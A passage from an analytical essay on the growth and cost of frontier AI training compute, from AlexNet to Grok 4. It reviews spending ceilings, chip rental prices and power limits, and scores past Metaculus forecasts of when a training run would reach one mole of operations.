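Part of the error comes from starting at AlphaGo Zero, which lies about 11 times above the line fitted to OpenAI's 12 published figures. Extending that line instead gives 4 × 10^30 FLOP, which is still 8,000 times too high. Errors in the estimate for Grok 4 can't account for the difference, because even if its true compute were 31 times larger, this lower projection would still be about 250 times too high.

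Amodei and Hernandez are only partly to blame for this. They wrote that past trends were not enough to predict how long the growth would last, and they expected it to continue for several more years only if the economic incentive was strong enough.

The slower fits from 2022 were also wrong when extended, but their projections were too low. The largest run in that dataset was Megatron-Turing, at 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP in October 2021. Doubling every 9.9 months from there, the rate fitted to large-scale models, would have led to only about 2 × 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, a twenty-fifth of the Grok 4 estimate. Doubling every 5.7 months, the rate for ordinary systems, would have led to about 2 × 10^26, within a factor of 2.5 of that estimate. The separate trend for large models, which Sevilla and colleagues had themselves doubted, therefore predicted the largest run less accurately than the trend for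 ordinary systems.

Training compute grew a billionfold from AlexNet to Grok 4, or about 30 doublings in 153 months. That averages one doubling every 5.1 months, almost exactly Epoch AI's current rate. But 18 of the 30 doublings came in the first five years, and the other 12 took nearly eight years.

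## What a run of this size costs and how money limits growth

The first 18 doublings after AlexNet were affordable because they started from two graphics cards. To stay on OpenAI's trend line after AlphaGo Zero, the cost of a run, already millions of dollars, had to grow nearly tenfold every year. In 2018, and again in 2022, analysts calculated when this growth would exhaust the budgets of companies and governments. When growth slowed, laboratories were still spending far less on any run than either set of limits.

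### Where the growth comes from

A run's compute is the number of chips times their peak speed, the running time and the utilization, so the growth rates of these factors multiply. A laboratory that used twice as many chips, each 40% faster, and ran them 20% longer would get 2 × 1.4 × 1.2 ≈ 3.4 times as much compute. The same growth can also be split by money:

training compute = spending × operations per dollar

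At a doubling every 3.4 months, compute grows by 2^(12/3.4), or about 11.5 times a year. Hardware prices have never fallen at anything like that pace. In 2018, AI Impacts put the long-run trend at ten times more computation per dollar every four years, and the more recent trend at ten times every 12 years. Epoch AI finds that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023. Spending has to supply the rest:

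| Growth in compute per year | Growth in operations per dollar per year | Growth in spending needed |
|---|---|---|
| 11.5 times | 1.2 times (tenfold in 12 years) | 9.5 times |
| 11.5 times | 1.5 times (since 2023) | 7.7 times |
| 11.5 times | 1.8 times (tenfold in 4 years) | 6.5 times |
| 5 times | 1.5 times (since 2023) | 3.4 times |

The last row uses the growth rate of frontier language models since 2020. Epoch AI's separate estimate that training costs have grown by a factor of 3.5 a year is consistent with that rate. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for more than three-quarters of the recent growth in compute, and better hardware accounts for the rest.

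Most of the extra money has bought more chips. Longer runs have contributed less. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) uses a figure of 1.2 times a year for growth in training time. Utilization can contribute even less, because it can't exceed 100%. Raising it from the 33% that OpenAI assumed to 50% would give a one-time increase in compute of about half.

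### Carey's spending ceilings

In a guest post for AI Impacts in July 2018, two months after OpenAI published its chart, Ryan Carey asked how long the trend could last. To answer this, he needed the cost of the largest run, the rate at which that cost was rising, and the most anyone could spend.

Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million, including preliminary experiments, based on two figures. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had said the hardware cost as much as $35 million, but other DeepMind projects used it too. Renting the TPUs for the final run at Google's public rate of $6.50 an hour would also have cost $35 million. Carey guessed that Google's own costs were a tenth of the public rate, so he put the final run at about $3 million.

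He set the ceiling for a private company at $20 billion, roughly the yearly research and development budget of Amazon or Google. The ceiling for the US government was $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, the share the Manhattan Project took at its peak. He then allowed for new hardware that might make computation 1,000 times cheaper, on top of the usual price decline.

OpenAI's post at the time gave a doubling time of 3.5 months, which means compute grew tenfold every 0.97 years. After allowing for falling prices, Carey calculated that the cost of the largest run grew tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Going from a cost of $10 million to $20 billion takes 3.3 tenfold increases, and going to $200 billion takes 4.3.

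His footnotes contain a small mistake. He subtracted the yearly fall in prices from 0.97, the number of years per tenfold increase, when he should have subtracted it from 1.03, the number of tenfold increases per year. The correct interval is 1.05 to 1.28 years, which brings every limit slightly closer:

| Ceiling | Carey's result | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion (private company) | 3.7–4.6 years | 3.5–4.2 years |
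| $200 billion (US government) | 4.9–6.0 years | 4.5–5.5 years |
| $200 billion, with hardware 1,000 times cheaper | 8.2–10.2 years | 7.7–9.3 years |

Carey summarized his result as 3.5 to 10 years at most. The spending ceilings were guesses, but changing them has little effect on the result. At this rate of growth, a budget ten times larger adds only about one year, and so does a starting cost ten times smaller.

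Greg Brockman of OpenAI had recently told a US House committee that he expected the growth to continue for five years on existing hardware. Carey called this a bold prediction. By his figures, private companies would have dropped out before the five years were up, and the government could have kept up for at most another year.

He also warned that his figures were upper bounds and that the trend could stop sooner, for instance if AI research proved less economically useful than expected. A run at his ceiling for private funding would have used about 1,900 moles of operations. Grok 4, released seven years after he wrote, used less than half as many.

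### Lohn and Musser's dates

Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser repeated the exercise in January 2022 for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Their report shares its main title, *AI and Compute*, with OpenAI's post. They started from the price of renting one of Google's third-generation TPUs, which at its advertised peak speed would take 57 hours to perform one petaflop/s-day of operations, at a cost of about $450.

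By this measure GPT-3 cost $1.65 million. Lohn and Musser chose a deliberately low price and assumed 100% utilization, so as not to exaggerate the problem, and thought $4.6 million was probably more accurate. OpenAI's line called for a run of 20,000 petaflop/s-days when GPT-3 came out, more than five times what GPT-3 used. By the end of 2021 it called for more than a million, at a cost of over $450 million. From there, at constant prices, the line soon overtakes some of the most expensive projects in science:

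| Date | What the largest run would cost as much as | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | The National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory | $3.5 billion |
| May 2023 | Finding the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion |
| October 2024 | One year of the Apollo programme, as a share of today's GDP | $450 billion |
| June 2026 | The entire US economy for a year | US GDP |

Cheaper hardware barely changes the date when the cost reaches US GDP. That date is November 2026 if compute per dollar doubles every four years, and May 2027 if it doubles every two. Lohn and Musser were sceptical even of the slower rate, because 32-bit operations per dollar had hardly improved since 2017. At cloud prices, Nvidia's A100 chip of 2020 offered only 5% more of these operations per dollar than the V100 of 2017. Most of the gain in training speed had come from using numbers with fewer bits, and a network stops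 working well if they have too few.

They also considered whether enough chips existed. They estimated that about 35 million AI chips entered data centres each year and assumed that each lasted three years. By December 2025, a single run on OpenAI's trend line would have needed all of these chips for their entire lives. The 35 million figure was rough and probably too high, but even a tenfold error would have moved the date by only about a year.

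Lohn and Musser's third concern was managing the traffic between chips, which they considered arguably the main obstacle to larger models. Megatron-Turing was too large for one chip, so each copy of the model occupied 280, with the layers spread over 35 servers and each layer split between eight chips. The chips had to keep exchanging results. Some experts doubted that developers could spread a transformer over many more chips than they already had.

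That obstacle proved much less serious than the other two. Megatron-Turing's developers had 4,480 chips. If Epoch AI is right that training Grok 4 took 246 million chip-hours, xAI would have needed more than 110,000 chips to finish in 90 days.

Lohn and Musser expected OpenAI's trend line to end within two or three years at the latest and suspected that it already had. They were right about that, but their expectation that progress would depend less on scaling up has proved less accurate, since compute kept growing about fivefold a year.

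### What the runs cost

Neither AlphaGo Zero nor GPT-3 came close to these ceilings. The $35 million cloud price for AlphaGo Zero may also be much too high. At $6.50 per TPU per hour, it implies about 5,600 TPUs running for 40 days. If the computer-Go mailing list's lower estimate of 1,500 TPUs is right, the price drops to about $9 million.

The cost of training AlphaStar is easier to estimate because DeepMind published the number of TPUs. The Register put it at $3,244,032, based on 384 TPUs running for 44 days at Google's rate of $8 an hour each, but added that DeepMind had no doubt received a steep discount.

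The usual estimate of GPT-3's training cost, $4.6 million, is based on the cloud price of Nvidia's V100 GPU. Other estimates went up to about $12 million. *The Colliding Exponentials of AI*, a 2020 essay, extrapolated from GPT-3's cost at tenfold growth a year, with no allowance for cheaper hardware, and arrived at $100 billion to $1 trillion for a run in 2025. It concluded that the trend could not last.

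Cloud prices are simple to use, but a large developer usually owns its chips or rents them under a private agreement. Cottier and colleagues therefore estimated the hardware's purchase price and charged each run only for the value the hardware lost during the run, which is called the amortized cost. They assumed that chips lose about 28% of their value in a year, because newer ones offer more for the same money. They then added the cost of electricity.

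They estimated that GPT-4's hardware cost $800 million to buy and that the run itself cost $40 million. The cost of the run is the better guide to whether a model is worth training, while the cost of the hardware better indicates who can afford to try. Estimates based on cloud prices were on average about twice the amortized costs, whereas Carey assumed a factor of ten for Google. If the ratio for AlphaGo Zero was also two, his starting cost was too low, and the trend would reach its limits somewhat sooner than he thought.

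| Run | Moles | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | 0.25–0.57 | $35 million | Cloud price, about 5,600 TPUs |
| AlphaStar (2019) | 0.34 | $3.2 million | Cloud price |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 0.52 | $4.6 million | Cloud price |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 35 | $40 million | Amortized hardware and electricity |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 830 | $730 million | 246 million chip-hours at the rent of November 2026 |

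Cottier and colleagues estimated that developing a model, including experiments and failed attempts, takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final training run. For the four models they studied in detail, research staff accounted for 29–49% of the development cost and electricity for 2–6%.

They found that the amortized cost of frontier runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Leaving out Google's TPUs, whose cost outsiders can only guess, raised the factor to about 3. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, gives a factor of 3.5 a year since 2020 and puts the cost of individual training programmes in 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

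The cost of the most expensive training run has grown more slowly recently. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* includes a chart, based on Epoch AI's data, that shows this cost rising about tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026. It therefore roughly doubled each year, which implies a record of around $400 million. Halving Grok 4's rental price to approximate its amortized cost gives a similar figure, about $360 million. The chart can't include runs whose developers disclosed too little for an estimate, so spending may have grown faster than it suggests.

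Costs never grew by a factor of 6.5 to 9.5 a year for long enough to stay on OpenAI's trend line. Growth fell below that trend when the largest runs cost perhaps $10 million, about a two-thousandth of Carey's ceiling for private spending. Amazon or Google could easily have paid ten times as much in 2019, but few people then had a commercial reason to spend $100 million on a single model. A calculation based on the largest possible budget could not account for that.

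### The price of one mole, then and now

An H100 has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilization:

- 0.4 × 9.9 × 10^14 ≈ 4.0 × 10^14 FLOP/s
- 6.022 × 10^23 FLOP ÷ 4.0 × 10^14 FLOP/s ≈ 1.5 × 10^9 seconds, or about 420,000 hours on one chip
- 420,000 chip-hours ÷ 200,000 chips ≈ 2.1 hours

A cluster of 200,000 such chips could therefore cross the Avogadro threshold in about two hours. The price depends on how one rents them. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives the latest figure, $2.95 per chip-hour on 28 November 2026, but does not identify the index behind it. Six weeks earlier, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared that transaction price with a median advertised price of $3.53. Nebius, which rents out AI chips, raised its list price to $4.50 in October,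 as Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reported. Customers who commit for a year pay less, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* tracks those contracts.

| Date | Kind of price | Per chip-hour | One mole |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | One-year contract | $1.70 | $0.71 million |
| March 2026 | One-year contract | $2.35 | $0.99 million |
| October 2026 | Actual rentals | $2.74 | $1.15 million |
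| October 2026 | Median advertised price | $3.53 | $1.48 million |
| October 2026 | Nebius list price | $4.50 | $1.89 million |
| November 2026 | Implied rental price | $2.95 | $1.24 million |

In 2019, a mole of operations cost about $9.7 million at AlphaStar's $8 an hour and 33% utilization. GPT-3 cost $4.6 million for half a mole, which is nearly the same price per mole. Over the seven years since 2019, the price has fallen by a factor of about eight. That rate amounts to a tenfold drop every eight years, in the middle of the 4 to 12 years that Carey assumed.

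The price has not fallen steadily, and over the past year it has risen. H100 rents rose by 35% between January 2026 and the autumn, according to figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Switching to newer chips doesn't necessarily lower the cost. Nvidia's B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 with 16-bit numbers, but in late November it cost $9.52 an hour to rent, 3.2 times as much. At that price and the same utilization, a mole costs about $1.8 million on a B200. Epoch AI's figure of 49% a year for performance per dollar is therefore a poor guide to how rental costs will change from year to year.

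### What limits growth now

The supply of AI chips has been growing more slowly than the largest runs. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If the largest run kept growing fivefold a year, its share of new chips would double annually. A run that started with a 2% share would need all new AI chips in less than six years.

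Training also competes for computing power with inference, which means running finished models for users. When rents for H100s rose in eastern China in September 2026, Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 highest price in the Yangtze River Delta rises again* attributed the increase mainly to inference, and noted that a leading AI application had restricted free use for lack of computing power. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year. But a company's compute budget also has to cover experiments and serving customers, so a developer can spend far more each year without training a much larger model.

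*Sovereign by necessity?* argues that power, capital and data are replacing chips as the binding limits. Rental prices, however, suggest that chips are still scarce. An A100 needs about three times as much energy per operation as a B200, so if electricity were scarce and new chips plentiful, data centres would replace their A100s and the rent for old chips would fall. But even six-year-old A100s cost more to rent than they did in January. Both shortages can exist at once, since one data centre may have spare power but be waiting for chips while another has chips it can't yet power.

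Power limits a single site more directly. Epoch AI reports that the largest AI data centres are approaching one gigawatt, about as much as a million US homes use. Suppose that half of this reaches B200 chips and the rest goes to cooling, networking and other equipment. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), a study of computing and storage costs, puts the B200 at 0.44 joules per 10^12 operations at peak speed. At 40% utilization, the site could then do the following:

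- 5 × 10^8 watts ÷ 0.44 joules × 10^12 FLOP × 0.4 ≈ 4.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s
- 4.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s × 100 days × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.9 × 10^27 FLOP, or about 6,500 moles

That is nearly eight times the compute used for Grok 4, so one gigawatt leaves room for a little over a year of fivefold annual growth beyond it. The same study finds that the energy needed per operation falls by about 31% a year. Even with that saving, and with runs getting 20% longer each year, power would have to nearly triple annually to sustain fivefold growth in compute. Past a gigawatt, developers have to build larger sites or split a run between several, which makes the coordination problem that worried Lohn and Musser even harder.

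Longer runs would reduce the demand for chips and power, but only to a limited extent. At a growth rate of 1.2 times a year, run length takes almost four years to double. A run that lasts much longer than a year also risks being overtaken by a competitor's run that started later with better chips and methods.

Money may be a tighter limit than it appears from amortized costs. At GPT-4's ratio of 20 to 1, a run with an amortized cost of $1 billion would need about $20 billion of hardware, which is Carey's ceiling for private spending. Companies can now raise such sums. Elon Musk said in 2026, and *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* also reported, that SpaceX had secured $40 billion in debt to buy chips and expand its AI data centres. The chips would be used for many models and for customers, so lenders need not believe that any single run is worth $20 billion, but they do need to expect that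 someone will still pay to use the chips after the run ends.

If budgets eventually grow only as fast as the economy, most of the growth in compute will have to come from better hardware. AI chips' performance per dollar currently doubles about every 20 months, close to the pace of the decades before deep learning. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* forecasts that training compute would take substantially longer than 20 months to double under such budgets.

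## Forecasting the crossing in 2018 and 2019

Several companies could have paid for a one-mole run in 2018, so the remaining uncertainty was how soon one of them would choose to do it and how soon outsiders would hear about it.

### Extrapolating from AlphaGo Zero

The simplest forecast starts at the record and applies a doubling time. With OpenAI's figure of about 1,800 petaflop/s-days for AlphaGo Zero:

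- 6,970 ÷ 1,800 ≈ 3.87
- log₂(3.87) ≈ 1.95 doublings

The table counts forward from October 2017. Its last column repeats the calculation with the later estimate for AlphaGo Zero, 0.57 mole, which is only 0.8 of a doubling short of one mole.

| Doubling time | Wait | Crossing | Crossing from 0.57 mole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months (OpenAI's trend) | 6.6 months | May 2018 | January 2018 |
| 6 months | 11.7 months | October 2018 | March 2018 |
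| 2 years (the trend before 2012) | 47 months | September 2021 | June 2019 |

OpenAI published the chart on 16 May 2018, about a week after the first of these projected crossing dates, which assumes a doubling time of 3.4 months.

The slowest rate gives the best forecast, mostly by luck, since Microsoft and Nvidia announced Megatron-Turing in October 2021. The compute of large runs was growing much faster than a doubling every two years, but AlphaGo Zero was so far ahead that other systems needed most of the time until then to catch up. More accurate information about AlphaGo Zero would have made the forecast worse, as the last column shows.

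A forecaster could instead have started from the fitted line, which is less sensitive to one unusual run. In October 2017, the line through OpenAI's 12 published figures is at about one eleventh of AlphaGo Zero's compute. It reaches one mole in April 2019, between the first and second Metaculus deadlines. But a single run can be ten times above or below the line, so this date is only a rough guide to when the first run will reach one mole.

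None of these dates is a probability, which is what Metaculus wanted. One way to get one is to count how often the record jumped far enough. By OpenAI's estimates, a new system beat the old record by more than a factor of 3.9 three times in the five years from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero: VGG did it, then Google's translation system, then AlphaGo Zero itself. That is about 0.6 jumps a year. If they arrive at random, the chance of at least one in t years is 1 − e^(−0.6t):

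- From OpenAI's post to the end of 2018: t ≈ 0.63, so 31%
- From 17 January 2019 to the end of that year: t ≈ 0.95, so 43%

Three jumps are too few to estimate a rate reliably. The model also doesn't account for how little the early jumps cost, and it is easier to devise in hindsight. Still, a forecaster in 2018 had everything needed to build it, and its forecasts are much less certain than the trend line's.

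### The two Avogadro questions

The 141 forecasters on Metaculus' question for 2018 ended at 40%, and the middle half of their answers lay between 30% and 45%. The question for 2019 opened on 17 January of that year and closed to new forecasts on 15 March, nine and a half months before the deadline. Its 68 forecasters ended at 70%. Metaculus resolved the question No on 1 February 2020.

The Brier score is a standard way to grade such forecasts. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where Yes counts as 1 and No as 0, so lower is better and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25:

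- 2018: (0.40 − 0)² = 0.16
- 2019: (0.70 − 0)² = 0.49

The average is 0.325, so the community would have done better by answering 50% both times.

The 2018 score probably overstates the crowd's accuracy, because it uses only the last forecast. Metaculus also gives a baseline score of −11.4 for the whole time the question was open. This score is the average over time of 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability given to the outcome that occurred. A crowd that stayed at 40% would have given No a probability of 0.6 and scored +26. A score of −11.4 corresponds to a p of 0.46, or a steady forecast of 54% for Yes, which would have had a Brier score of 0.29. The crowd must therefore have spent much of the year well above 40%.

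Individual forecasters typically did even worse. Metaculus' peer score compares a forecast with everyone else's, and the community median scored +13.4, so it again beat the typical contributor.

These two results say little about the crowd's skill. If its probabilities of 40% and 70% had been exactly right, there would still have been a 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% chance of two Noes. Under the random-jump model, the chance was 0.69 × 0.57 = 39%. The results therefore favour that model over the crowd by only about two to one.

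Even that treats the two questions as independent, which they weren't. Both concerned the same event, and anybody who overestimated the growth of compute was likely to be wrong twice. To distinguish events that happen 70% of the time from events that happen 60% of the time, with the gap equal to two standard errors, takes about 84 independent questions:

4 × 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 0.1² = 84

### The AI Metaculus workshop

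More of the reasoning survives from a smaller project. On 30 January 2019, Lagerros (2019) asked people with a strong forecasting record to join a new site, in *Inviting EA forecasters to AI forecasting platform*. ("EA" is effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.) Jacob Lagerros and Ben Goldhaber ran the site with money from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative to help organisations that work on AI safety and policy. Every two weeks they held online workshops and paid prizes of $400 and $200 for the best comments. The site was evidently AI Metaculus, an offshoot of Metaculus for questions about AI.

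A workshop in 2019 considered three questions about how OpenAI's trend might fail. Each was about whether, by 2024, there would have been a two-year period in which the compute of the largest training run grew less than a given amount, which was 2-fold in one question, 8-fold in another and 32-fold in the third. OpenAI's doubling time implied growth of about 130-fold in two years, so growth could slow considerably before even the 32-fold question resolved Yes.

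Participants first listed ambiguities in the wording and wrote down a quick estimate. They then worked on a shared document for half an hour, discussed it and revised their numbers. Five people gave opening estimates for all three questions, and a sixth gave one for the 8-fold question only:

| Two-year interval without | Equivalent doubling time | Opening estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold growth | 24 months | 10–30% | 20% |
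| 8-fold growth | 8 months | 40–60% | 50% |
| 32-fold growth | 4.8 months | 60–90% | 80% |

The discussion changed people's estimates very little. Two participants recorded a full set of final estimates. One gave 25%, 60% and 90%, and the other gave 14%, 40% and 80%. A seventh person, who expected growth to slow, had given ranges instead of single numbers, including 30–65% for an interval without a doubling.

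The notes also include a base rate from 2012 to 2018, the years of fastest growth. That span contains five overlapping two-year periods. The training compute record at least doubled in four of them, grew at least tenfold in three, and grew 32-fold in one or two.

The participants seem to have taken that 20% more or less directly as the answer to the first question. But the question allowed any two-year interval up to 2024, and about two and a half of them fit end to end into the five years that remained. One participant noticed this and suggested that the better base rate was the share of five-year periods that contained a slow two-year stretch. Nobody worked it out. A rough version treats the intervals as independent:

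- No doubling: 1 − 0.8^2.5 ≈ 43%
- No 8-fold growth (using the tenfold figure): 1 − 0.6^2.5 ≈ 72%
- No 32-fold growth: between 1 − 0.4^2.5 ≈ 90% and 1 − 0.2^2.5 ≈ 98%

All three are well above the median estimates. The true chances were probably even higher, because intervals may overlap and one slow stretch at any point is enough to meet the condition in a question of this kind.

Another participant based a forecast on hardware and investment. Computation per dollar and investment would each double every year, so compute would grow fourfold a year, or 16-fold in two years. Since 16 lies between 8 and 32, compute would probably grow at least 8-fold in a two-year interval, but probably not 32-fold. The predicted growth rate was very close to the 4.1-fold a year that Epoch AI later found for notable models between 2010 and May 2024. The two components were less accurate, since spending has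 recently grown faster than predicted and computation per dollar more slowly. The forecast's weakness was that it treated growth as smooth. Compute can average 16-fold growth every two years and still barely grow in the two years after a large jump.

Cost was the main reason for expecting a slowdown. The third question would resolve Yes unless the record grew 32-fold about two and a half times in five years, or nearly 6,000-fold overall. At constant prices, Ryan Carey's figure of $10 million for AlphaGo Zero would grow to almost $60 billion, three times the ceiling he had proposed for private companies in an article for AI Impacts. The participants discussed how likely anyone was to reach that ceiling, and listed organisations that might spend more than $20 million on one experiment. They rated DeepMind as highly likely to do so and OpenAI as likely. Microsoft and Nvidia, which later announced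 the first run clearly above a mole, were listed without a rating.

The group was less prepared for the kind of system that would set the next records. One participant pointed out that supervised models, which learn from existing examples, took several orders of magnitude less compute to train than game-playing agents. Another cited GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of February 2019, as an example of research that needed a lot of data but not much compute. The site's median estimate for GPT-2 was under 100 petaflop/s-days, less than a seventieth of a mole. Both remarks were reasonable in early 2019. A little over a year later, OpenAI scaled up the same kind of model and used more compute than it had estimated for AlphaGo Zero.

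According to the notes, the participant who expected a slowdown said they would change their view if each extra unit of computation began to bring in a lot of money. This is roughly what happened once companies could sell access to large language models.

### How the three questions turned out

The later record gives two sets of answers, depending on when the first interval may begin.

If the interval may begin in late 2017, all three questions resolve Yes, much sooner than anybody at the workshop expected. AlphaGo Zero appeared in October 2017 at about 1,800 petaflop/s-days. No public run had doubled that by the end of October 2019, since even a generous estimate for AlphaStar is about 2,800. Without a doubling, there was no 8-fold or 32-fold growth either, so all three slowdowns had already occurred a few months after the workshop.

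If the intervals must begin in 2019, the second and third answers are still Yes, because from mid-2019 to mid-2021 the record rose only from AlphaGo Zero's level to GPT-3's. The first answer is No by a margin of about 1%, since OpenAI's figure for GPT-3, 3,640 petaflop/s-days, is about 2.02 times the 1,800 for AlphaGo Zero. With the later estimate for AlphaGo Zero, GPT-3 did not beat the record, and the first answer changes to Yes.

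The participants had estimated a 20% chance of an interval without a doubling. Their Brier score is either good (0.04) or bad (0.64), depending on the starting date and on a number that OpenAI published without showing its calculation.

### From AlphaStar to 200,000 petaflop/s-days

AI Metaculus also had questions about the largest published run by the middle of 2019 and of 2020. Around April 2019, a commenter on the second of these made a careful extrapolation:

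1. OpenAI's chart has about 15 notable projects in seven years, or 2.7 in the 15 months that remained until July 2020.
2. If projects come at random times and each is larger than the one before, the last is also the largest. The last of 2.7 projects should come after 15 × 2.7 ÷ 3.7 ≈ 10.9 months.
3. At the trend's doubling time, 10.9 months allow just over three doublings.
4. AlphaStar used 28,000 petaflop/s-days, so the largest run should use more than 200,000.

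The second step improves on reading the trend line at the deadline. Laboratories publish only a few large runs a year, so the record at any time is usually several months old and doesn't reflect the growth since then. However, the step assumes that every notable project sets a record, while the workshop counted about one record a year.

The largest run published by July 2020 was GPT-3, with 3,640 petaflop/s-days, so the forecast was about 55 times too high. Most of the error came from starting at 28,000, the forum estimate for AlphaStar's January version. That estimate treated frozen agents as learners and is almost 16 times AlphaGo Zero's 1,800. The same three doublings from AlphaGo Zero would have led to about 14,400 petaflop/s-days, four times too high.

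The workshop notes use a similar figure. They put AlphaStar at 10 to 25 and AlphaGo Zero at 1.8, evidently in thousands of petaflop/s-days, and conclude that tenfold annual growth was holding up so far. AlphaStar's range of 10,000 to 25,000 petaflop/s-days equals 1.4 to 3.6 moles of operations. By that estimate, DeepMind had crossed the Avogadro threshold in January 2019, the month Metaculus opened its second question about it.

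DeepMind's October 2019 paper gave the number of learning agents in the later version, which removed most of the support for these figures. The Avogadro question had closed to forecasts seven months earlier. A forecaster in the spring could not have known the right number, but could have noticed that the estimate depended on one reading of one sentence in a blog post. Giving that reading a 50% chance would have kept AlphaGo Zero as an alternative starting point.

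### Dates and publication lag

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* describe resolution criteria as "the backbone of any forecasting question". For a compute threshold, the criteria must first specify which date counts. The day a run starts, the day it ends and the day outsiders learn of it can be far apart. OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, trained for ten months and used 800 petaflop/s-days, or 0.11 mole. At the workshop, the organisers ruled that the date of the first public announcement counted.

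The titles of the two Avogadro questions use the words "be trained", which suggests that the deadline applies to the date of training. On that reading, a run from December 2019 would count even if its developer did not disclose it until 2021. According to the workshop notes, developers reveal most experiments only one to three years afterwards, but Metaculus resolved the 2019 question 32 days after the deadline.

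No hidden run from 2019 has come to light, so resolving the question so quickly did no harm, but it would have mattered a year later. A third Metaculus question, with a deadline of the end of 2020 and the same timetable, would have resolved No in February 2021. Ten months after that, DeepMind revealed that it had trained Gopher in late 2020 with, by its own count, just over a mole of operations.

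A question writer can avoid this by counting only runs announced before the deadline, but forecasters then have to predict how open the laboratories will be as well as how large their runs are. The writer can instead count runs by training date and wait a year or two before resolving the question. This keeps the question closer to what people want to know but delays scoring.

### Whose estimate decides

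Developers rarely state a training run's total compute, so a forecasting question usually has to name who will estimate it and specify what happens if they don't. Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) asked whether the US government would find that a model had used at least 10^26 FLOP before 2026. Its 32 forecasters gave that a 90% chance. Metaculus annulled the question on 20 January 2025, probably because President Trump that day revoked the executive order requiring developers to report runs of this size. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3 passed 10^26 FLOP that same year, so the forecasters may have been right about the compute, although they received no credit because the question was annulled.

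Forecasting questions that rely on published tables can also fail to resolve clearly. Metaculus' *What will be the lowest tabulated cost of a teraflop* (2018) attracted 47 forecasters but resolved "Ambiguous".

A forecasting question that relies on a database is safer if it also gives the date on which to read it. After a revision like Epoch AI's for AlphaGo Zero, people who read the same table in different years can reach different answers about which runs set records.

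Our World in Data lists the best grade of estimate as accurate to within a factor of 3, so a run needs an estimate of about three moles before there is a 95% chance that it used more than one. Among the early candidates, Google's PaLM, at 4.2 moles, is the first to meet that standard. The standard is too strict for a run like Megatron-Turing, whose developers published the parameter and token counts. Still, nobody can observe the true number of operations, so a forecasting question should refer to somebody's central estimate instead.

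The same problem affects a current question, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), which has a threshold of 10^27 FLOP (about 1,660 moles) and a deadline of 1 June 2027. When it opened, the largest known run was Grok 4, at half the threshold. This twofold gap was smaller than the error in even a well-graded estimate, and the RAND Forecasting Initiative notes that exact figures for leading models are often proprietary.

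### What counts as one run

The 12 learning agents in AlphaStar's final league trained together and used about a third of a mole of operations in total, or about 0.03 of a mole each. The workshop's rule was to count the training of one particular system, which leaves unclear whether a league is one system or twelve. The league can sensibly be counted as one, because the main agents learned by competing against the others.

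The workshop also excluded architecture search, but OpenAI had included one such search on its chart. A forecaster who took data from the chart and used the workshop's rule to decide what counted was therefore using two definitions. A forecasting question about the Avogadro threshold also needs rules for counting self-play and repeated operations, because the totals for AlphaGo Zero and Gopher depend on them.

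Even a clearly defined threshold question isn't informative about everything its readers care about. The AI Metaculus organisers later criticised their own question about 32-fold growth because a forecaster could answer it from how often laboratories run very large experiments, without considering budgets or how many chips can work on one job. The Avogadro questions have the same weakness, since the two No resolutions mainly reflect that nobody is known to have wanted such a run enough to do it.

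The organisers handled such cases by asking what a laboratory could do if it tried, and letting a council of technical experts decide. For the Avogadro threshold, that question would have been too easy, since anyone with AlphaGo Zero's hardware could have reached a mole of operations by running it for longer. It would be more useful to ask separately about spending and publication, with one question on the most that any company spends on a single run and another on the largest run that appears in a named database two years after the deadline.

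## Later forecasts of the largest run and how they scored

Metaculus later asked about the size of the largest run in a database and the cost of the most expensive one. The answer to each question is an amount rather than a yes or no, so a forecaster draws a curve that spreads probability over the possible amounts. The site combines the curves and reports the median, which has half the probability on each side, and the 25th and 75th percentiles, which enclose the middle half. If the crowd is well calibrated, the true amount should fall between those two percentiles about half the time.

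A yes-or-no question about reaching one mole resolves No whether the largest run is 0.1 mole or 0.9 mole. A forecast that gives a probability distribution over the size of the largest run can be scored on how close it was. It also gives the probability that the run will exceed any given threshold.

### The 2021 question on maximum compute

Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021) opened on 14 January 2021 and covered a series of dates, with the final resolution due at the end of 2030. For the first date, Metaculus had 43 forecasters:

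| | Petaflop/s-days | Moles |
|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 7,718 | 1.1 |
| Median | 16,980 | 2.4 |
| 75th percentile | 37,330 | 5.4 |
| Result | 13,500 | 1.9 |

The forecast's median was about a quarter too high. The result fell at roughly the 43rd percentile of the forecast, based on interpolation on a logarithmic scale, which is about as favorable as a single result can be.

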